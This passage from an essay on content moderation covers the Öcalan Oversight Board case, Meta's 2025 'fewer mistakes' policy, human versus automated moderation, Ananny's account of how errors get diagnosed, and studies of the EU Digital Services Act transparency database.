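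After the Board took the case, Facebook discovered that it had a rule permitting the post. Its internal guidance from 2017, written partly in response to concern about Öcalan's imprisonment, allowed users to discuss the conditions in which a listed person was held. Facebook failed to transfer the guidance when it moved to a new review system in 2018. For about three years, the text was only in a training annex, where moderators were unlikely to find it. Facebook had never published the guidance, so users could not point out that it was missing.

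The removal was an enforcement error under Facebook's full set of rules, but the two moderators seem to have applied the rules they had been given. The Board thought that even those rules did not justify the removal, because a call to discuss solitary confinement is not support for terrorism. Bad instructions were therefore part of the problem, and "error" here refers to both the lost page and the broad reading of "support".

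The case also shows that the argument from scale assumes mistakes are scattered and independent. If two reviewers each misjudge one post in a hundred, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misjudge the same post only once in ten thousand, so a second review is an excellent safeguard. But a second review does not help when both reviewers lack the same page of guidance, because they will make the same mistake every time. Such mistakes also fall repeatedly on people who discuss one subject, here the treatment of prisoners.

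Facebook told the Board that it was "not technically feasible" to count the posts it had removed while the guidance was missing. It did not measure error rates for individual rules within its policy on dangerous people and organizations. It had separate error rates for moderators and for software but refused to share them, saying the Board did not reasonably need them for its decision.

Without such figures, neither case can show how common its kind of failure is. The Board reviews a small number of cases that it selects itself, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Douek cites a report for the French government that similarly says isolated failures cannot prove that a whole system has failed. Isolated failures also cannot prove that the system works. A company that calls a removal a rare mistake is making a claim about frequency too, and in the Öcalan case Facebook had no count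 to support such a claim.

### Meta's promise of fewer mistakes

In January 2025 Meta announced a major policy change under the title "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". Joel Kaplan wrote the announcement, and had also co-written the 2016 announcement of the exception for newsworthy posts. He said that Meta removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of these removals might have been mistakes. That is close to the rate in the invented example above, where one in six removals was a mistake even though the platform was right 99 percent of the time.

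As part of the plan, Meta would raise the level of confidence its software needed to remove a post and use it to search mainly for serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. It would act on lesser violations only after someone complained. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off in which the company would "catch less bad stuff" but take down fewer innocent people's posts. Meta also ended its fact-checking program in the United States and dropped some restrictions on what users could say about immigration and gender.

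The early results were consistent with this trade-off. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta wrote that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of content views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08 percent, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. Changes this small over one quarter can have other causes, and a company that removes less content tends to make fewer wrongful removals even if its decisions are no more accurate.

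Kaplan defined a mistake as removing a post that may not have broken the rules, that is, misapplying a rule. A higher threshold addresses that problem, but dropping a restriction on what people may say about immigration does not, because a moderator who enforced it in 2024 was applying the rule correctly. Meta no longer wanted the rule, perhaps for good reasons. But describing both changes as "fewer mistakes" makes a decision about permitted speech look like a technical repair.

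The headline figure cannot distinguish the effect of having fewer rules from that of more careful moderation. Once a rule is gone, moderators can no longer misapply it, so the count of mistakes falls even if they are no more careful than before. Meta could separate the two effects by having reviewers judge the same sample of posts under both the old and new rules.

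## Accountability when software makes the decision

Roberts wrote about moderation while technology companies were hoping that software would take it over, which she doubted it could. "Abuse", published in 2021 but using web sources from 2017 and 2018, explains that software such as PhotoDNA could catch known pictures. New posts were much harder, since their meaning might depend on how an image, a caption and a local reference fitted together. For such posts, she wrote, a human reviewer was still cheaper and more practical. New images of child abuse also reached human reviewers, and every moderator she had spoken to in nine years of research had seen such material.

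Roberts also argued that people did much of the work in systems that looked automatic. After the 2016 American election, when public discussion of social media centered on algorithms, she wrote in *Social Media's Silent Filter* that "algorithms are not the whole story". Her 2019 book describes more than 100,000 commercial moderators, whose work, she notes, includes training AI systems. A review in *boundary 2* quotes a later chapter in which she calls the enthusiasm for "AI everywhere" "aspirational at its core".

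Her technical point is dated, because by 2026 a large language model can apply a written rule to a post it has never seen, using the picture, the caption and any words inside the image. A current model would easily read the Portuguese words that Instagram's software missed in the breast cancer post. It would very probably recognize *The Terror of War* too, and could explain the photograph's history.

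Even a model that understood the photograph might still have deleted it. The rulebook leaked from oDesk allowed reviewers no exceptions for news, and a model that followed this rule would delete the picture as reliably as a trained reviewer would.

Roberts's point about labor has held up better. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), a study based on workshops with 33 moderation professionals, describes a "similarly invisible workforce" that labels the examples from which automated tools learn. Software trained on these labels can repeat old decisions. If reviewers delete a war photograph under a bad rule and the company trains software on their decisions, the software will learn to delete it too.

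### Blaming the machine

In 2016 Hansen blamed an algorithm for the removal, and the claim has persisted despite evidence against it. Müller-Helle wrote in *Napalm Girl as Data Set* (2025) that Facebook's filtering system had "automatically deleted" the photograph. Later in the article she describes a filter detecting the picture and a human moderator deleting it. She also repeats the Reuters finding about the training sessions, which is hard to reconcile with an automatic deletion.

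In a footnote, Müller-Helle quotes Roberts's earlier explanation of how such a misreading comes about. Roberts argues in "Digital Detritus" that opacity makes platforms seem objective to the public, "driven by machine/machine-like rote behavior". People who cannot see anyone making a decision can easily imagine that a machine made it, and machines don't seem to have opinions about nudity or war.

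Egeland needed a different rule, or a reviewer with the authority to make an exception. People who think that software misjudged the photograph will instead ask for the wrong remedy, either better software or a person to check its decisions. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law that obliges platforms to explain and report their moderation decisions, also requires them to involve people in handling users' complaints. This is a sensible protection against software errors, but a person trained on Facebook's 2016 rules would have rejected a complaint about the photograph.

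### Where the error lies

In *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error*, Ananny (2022) gives a general account of why the diagnosis matters. His main example comes from a task force he served on at the University of Southern California, where he teaches communication. When the pandemic moved teaching online in 2020, the university relied on software to supervise exams. Such programs lock a student's computer, record keystrokes, and use the camera to track the student's head and eyes. They flag behavior that resembles patterns they have learned to associate with cheating, and the school then investigates.

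The task force had to find out whether the software treated students of color differently. It confirmed that the face detector made more errors with dark-skinned students. The vendor advised these students to light their faces from the front and keep their heads still. It also promised an update, but would not let the university arrange an independent check of the improvement.

Ananny then asks where the error was. If it was in the data used to train the software, the vendor had to collect better data. But the program also required a silent room with nothing moving in the background, which many students in shared homes could not provide. In that case the university was at fault for no longer supplying those conditions. Teachers might also mistake repeated flags against Black students for proof of cheating, so they needed to learn how the software produced them. And the university wanted automated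 supervision partly because it ran large classes with as little labor as possible, a problem that only smaller classes or a different kind of assessment would solve.

The university stopped using the program, citing concerns about fairness and privacy. The task force had found no evidence that the program had harmed anyone, so this was a fairly responsible precaution. But the task force's argument rested mainly on the software's unreliability, and the university kept its large classes and plagiarism detectors. Ananny concludes that people create errors rather than discover them, in the sense that an institution that calls something an error also chooses a cause, a responsible party and a fix.

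The photograph allows a similar range of choices:

| Where the mistake lay | Who was responsible | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Software misread the picture | Engineers | Better image recognition |
| A reviewer misapplied the rule | The reviewer or the trainers | Retraining |
| The rule had no exception for news | Policy staff | A new rule |
| The system left no time for judgment | Executives | More time and expertise for each decision |

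Facebook's statement that it had "ended up making a mistake" fits every row, so people can't tell from it alone whether to expect new software or a new rule.

A weakness of Ananny's method is that the list of possible causes can grow without limit, and he gives no way to choose among them. Sometimes a narrow diagnosis is enough, as in his own example of the airline TUI. Its software assumed that passengers registered as "Miss" were children weighing about 77 pounds, when many were women and should have counted as about 152. The airline switched to using passengers' ages. Ananny reasonably asks what other assumptions about gender such software contains, but the airline could calculate the weight of its planes correctly without answering that question. In the photograph's case, the account of the training sessions already rules out retraining as the fix.

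In the 2025 collection on technological failures, Ananny and Hudson add that some apparent errors may be better described as loopholes. They cite Eugene Jang's article about healthcare companies that knowingly used faulty decision software for financial gain. Such a company can correct each bad decision that someone notices and still profit from the rest.

Ananny's 2022 article makes a point close to Roberts's suspicion that the word "error" protects a business practice. He seems to have reached it without her article, since neither his article nor the introduction to the collection cites her. He does cite Gillespie's book, so the lines of thought are not wholly separate. His examples from exams, aviation and policing suggest that the pattern extends beyond social media, but they add no evidence about Facebook's motives.

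### What users need to be told

A user cannot dispute a company's diagnosis without knowing what happened. *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?* (Suzor, Myers West and colleagues, 2019) examines 380 reports that users sent to Onlinecensorship.org between November 2015 and August 2017, a period that includes the photograph's removal. In 108 of the reports, users did not know what content had prompted the platform's action. Only half of the users felt confident that they understood the action. The owner of one Australian Facebook page with many contributors learned only that some post contained "malicious or misleading content" and never found out which one.

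About a quarter of the people who wrote to the site suspected political motives, and their suspicions contradicted each other. One user thought that Facebook's young employees punished conservatives, while another thought that its male moderators were hostile to feminists. The people who wrote in were probably angrier than most, so the percentages do not describe users in general, but the reports do show what information was missing.

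Suzor and colleagues want a notice to identify the post and the rule, say how the platform found the post, and describe the people or software behind the decision. They are more cautious about disclosing complaints from other users. The internet company Cloudflare once told a neo-Nazi website who had reported its content, which contributed to campaigns of harassment against those people. The article cites Roberts's 2016 chapter on commercial moderation but not "Digital Detritus". Its proposal still addresses her complaint quite directly, because a user who knows the rule and the reason may be able to tell whether the moderator followed the rule.

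The DSA made much of this compulsory. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post must give the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The statement has to cover:

- what the platform did, for instance removing the post or showing it to fewer people;
- the facts it relied on, and whether it acted on a complaint;
- whether software detected the post or took part in the decision;
- the law or the term of service that the post broke, and why;
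- how the user can challenge the decision.

Under Article 24(5), platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Article 15 requires regular transparency reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools.

### What the platforms reported

As written, these duties would have given Egeland nearly everything he lacked, but early practice fell far short of them. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analyzed 131 million statements that the largest platforms, including shopping sites and app stores, submitted over ten days in November 2023. Platforms based 99.8 percent of the decisions they reported on their own terms of service and only 0.2 percent on the law. This fits Roberts's claim that the companies themselves already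 regulate social media.

The database gives platforms up to 5,000 characters to describe the facts behind a decision. Facebook and Instagram used one stock sentence for posts, "This content was determined to violate terms of use", and another for accounts. Facebook always cited the same section of its terms as the rule violated. TikTok used a template in 98.5 percent of its statements and Google Shopping in 99.5 percent. The shopping site AliExpress showed that a platform could do better. It told one seller, for example, that a listing gave the wrong brand name.

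Kaushal and colleagues doubt that such formulas are specific enough, though they leave the legal question open. They studied the database rather than the notices shown to users, which may have contained more information. But an outsider reading Facebook's entries could not have told a famous war photograph from ordinary pornography. The e-mail Facebook sent to Aftenposten in 2016 was far more informative, because it listed the forbidden body parts and the permitted exceptions.

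Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, asked whether the entries were even consistent. They took all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023 to January 2024, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. The results on automation were especially poor:

| Platform | In the database | In its own report |
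|---|---|---|
| X | No use of automation at all | Automation in 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts |
| TikTok | 95% of removals automated | 45% of removals automated |
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions | 94% of removals automatic |

The periods overlap only partly, and TikTok's reported figure excludes advertisements, so some difference was to be expected. X's entries are implausible even without the comparison. X claimed to have acted on every post on the day it appeared, without automated help, and labeled 99.8 percent of the affected material as synthetic media.

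Facebook's discrepancy may come from how it defines "partly automated." It gave nearly all its decisions that label, perhaps because employees check samples of the software's work. Trujillo and colleagues argue that if nobody looked at a post before the software removed it, the decision was fully automated. They are right about what a user would want to know, because a later check of other posts does not mean that a person considered the user's own.

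Some inconsistencies had innocent causes. Snapchat reported complaints from "trusted flaggers" before any organization held that status under the DSA, apparently because Snapchat ran an internal program with the same name. The rules were also new, and the database had flaws, such as the lack of a proper category for restrictions on whole accounts. These studies therefore show that early reporting was poor, but they cannot establish how platforms report today.

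The Commission has since required platforms to collect the figures for their transparency reports in a common template, starting in July 2025, with the first such reports due in early 2026. It has also begun to enforce the law, opening formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over moderation, and fining the company 120 million euros two years later. The fine concerned X's blue check marks, its advertising register and researchers' access to data, not the reasons it gives users for removing their posts.

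### Who decides what counts as correct

A common template makes error rates easier to compare, but a rate still depends on what the platform counts as an error. One method is to count successful appeals. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, and 1,000 of them broke no rule. If users appeal only 100 of those 1,000 removals and win every time, the platform can report an error rate of 1 percent when the true rate is 10 percent. Poor explanations lower the reported rate, because users who do not know which rule the platform applied are less likely to appeal.

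A platform can avoid that problem by having reviewers judge a random sample of removals again. If they check 1,000 and disagree with 20, the error rate is 2 percent. But the reviewers apply the company's rules. An outside panel might agree that those 20 were mistakes and object to another 80 removals because it found the rule itself unreasonable. Its error rate would be 10 percent, and both rates would be calculated correctly.

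Deleting *The Terror of War* in August 2016 was correct by Facebook's standard. Müller-Helle quotes a moderator in the Philippines, interviewed for the documentary *The Cleaners*, who said that "the number one grave error is approving a nude photo". Moderators there could lose their jobs if more than 3 percent of their decisions were wrong. A reviewer who recognized the photograph and left it up would have risked an error on her record. Two months later, after Facebook announced its exception for newsworthy posts, the same deletion could have counted as a mistake.

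Large language models have this problem too. A company can test a model against thousands of posts that its own reviewers have labeled, but a high score shows only that the model agrees with the reviewers, not that the rule is good.

The models could easily replace the stock sentences with a specific explanation for every removal. But a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the decision. An auditor can test this by changing the detail given as the reason and running the post through the model again. If the stated reason for removing a picture was its caption, but the model still removes the picture with a harmless caption, the explanation was at best incomplete.

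Outsiders cannot make such checks with the public database because it does not contain the posts. Suzor and colleagues argued in 2019 that the total number of removals does not show whether the decisions were good, and that independent researchers need detailed data on individual cases. Article 40 of the DSA gives approved researchers a way to get data from the largest platforms, although Trujillo and colleagues cite investigations that found widespread obstacles.

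An independent panel with access to the posts, the rules in force at the time and the recorded reasons for each decision could publish separate figures for decisions that broke the platform's rules and decisions that followed a rule the panel considers bad.
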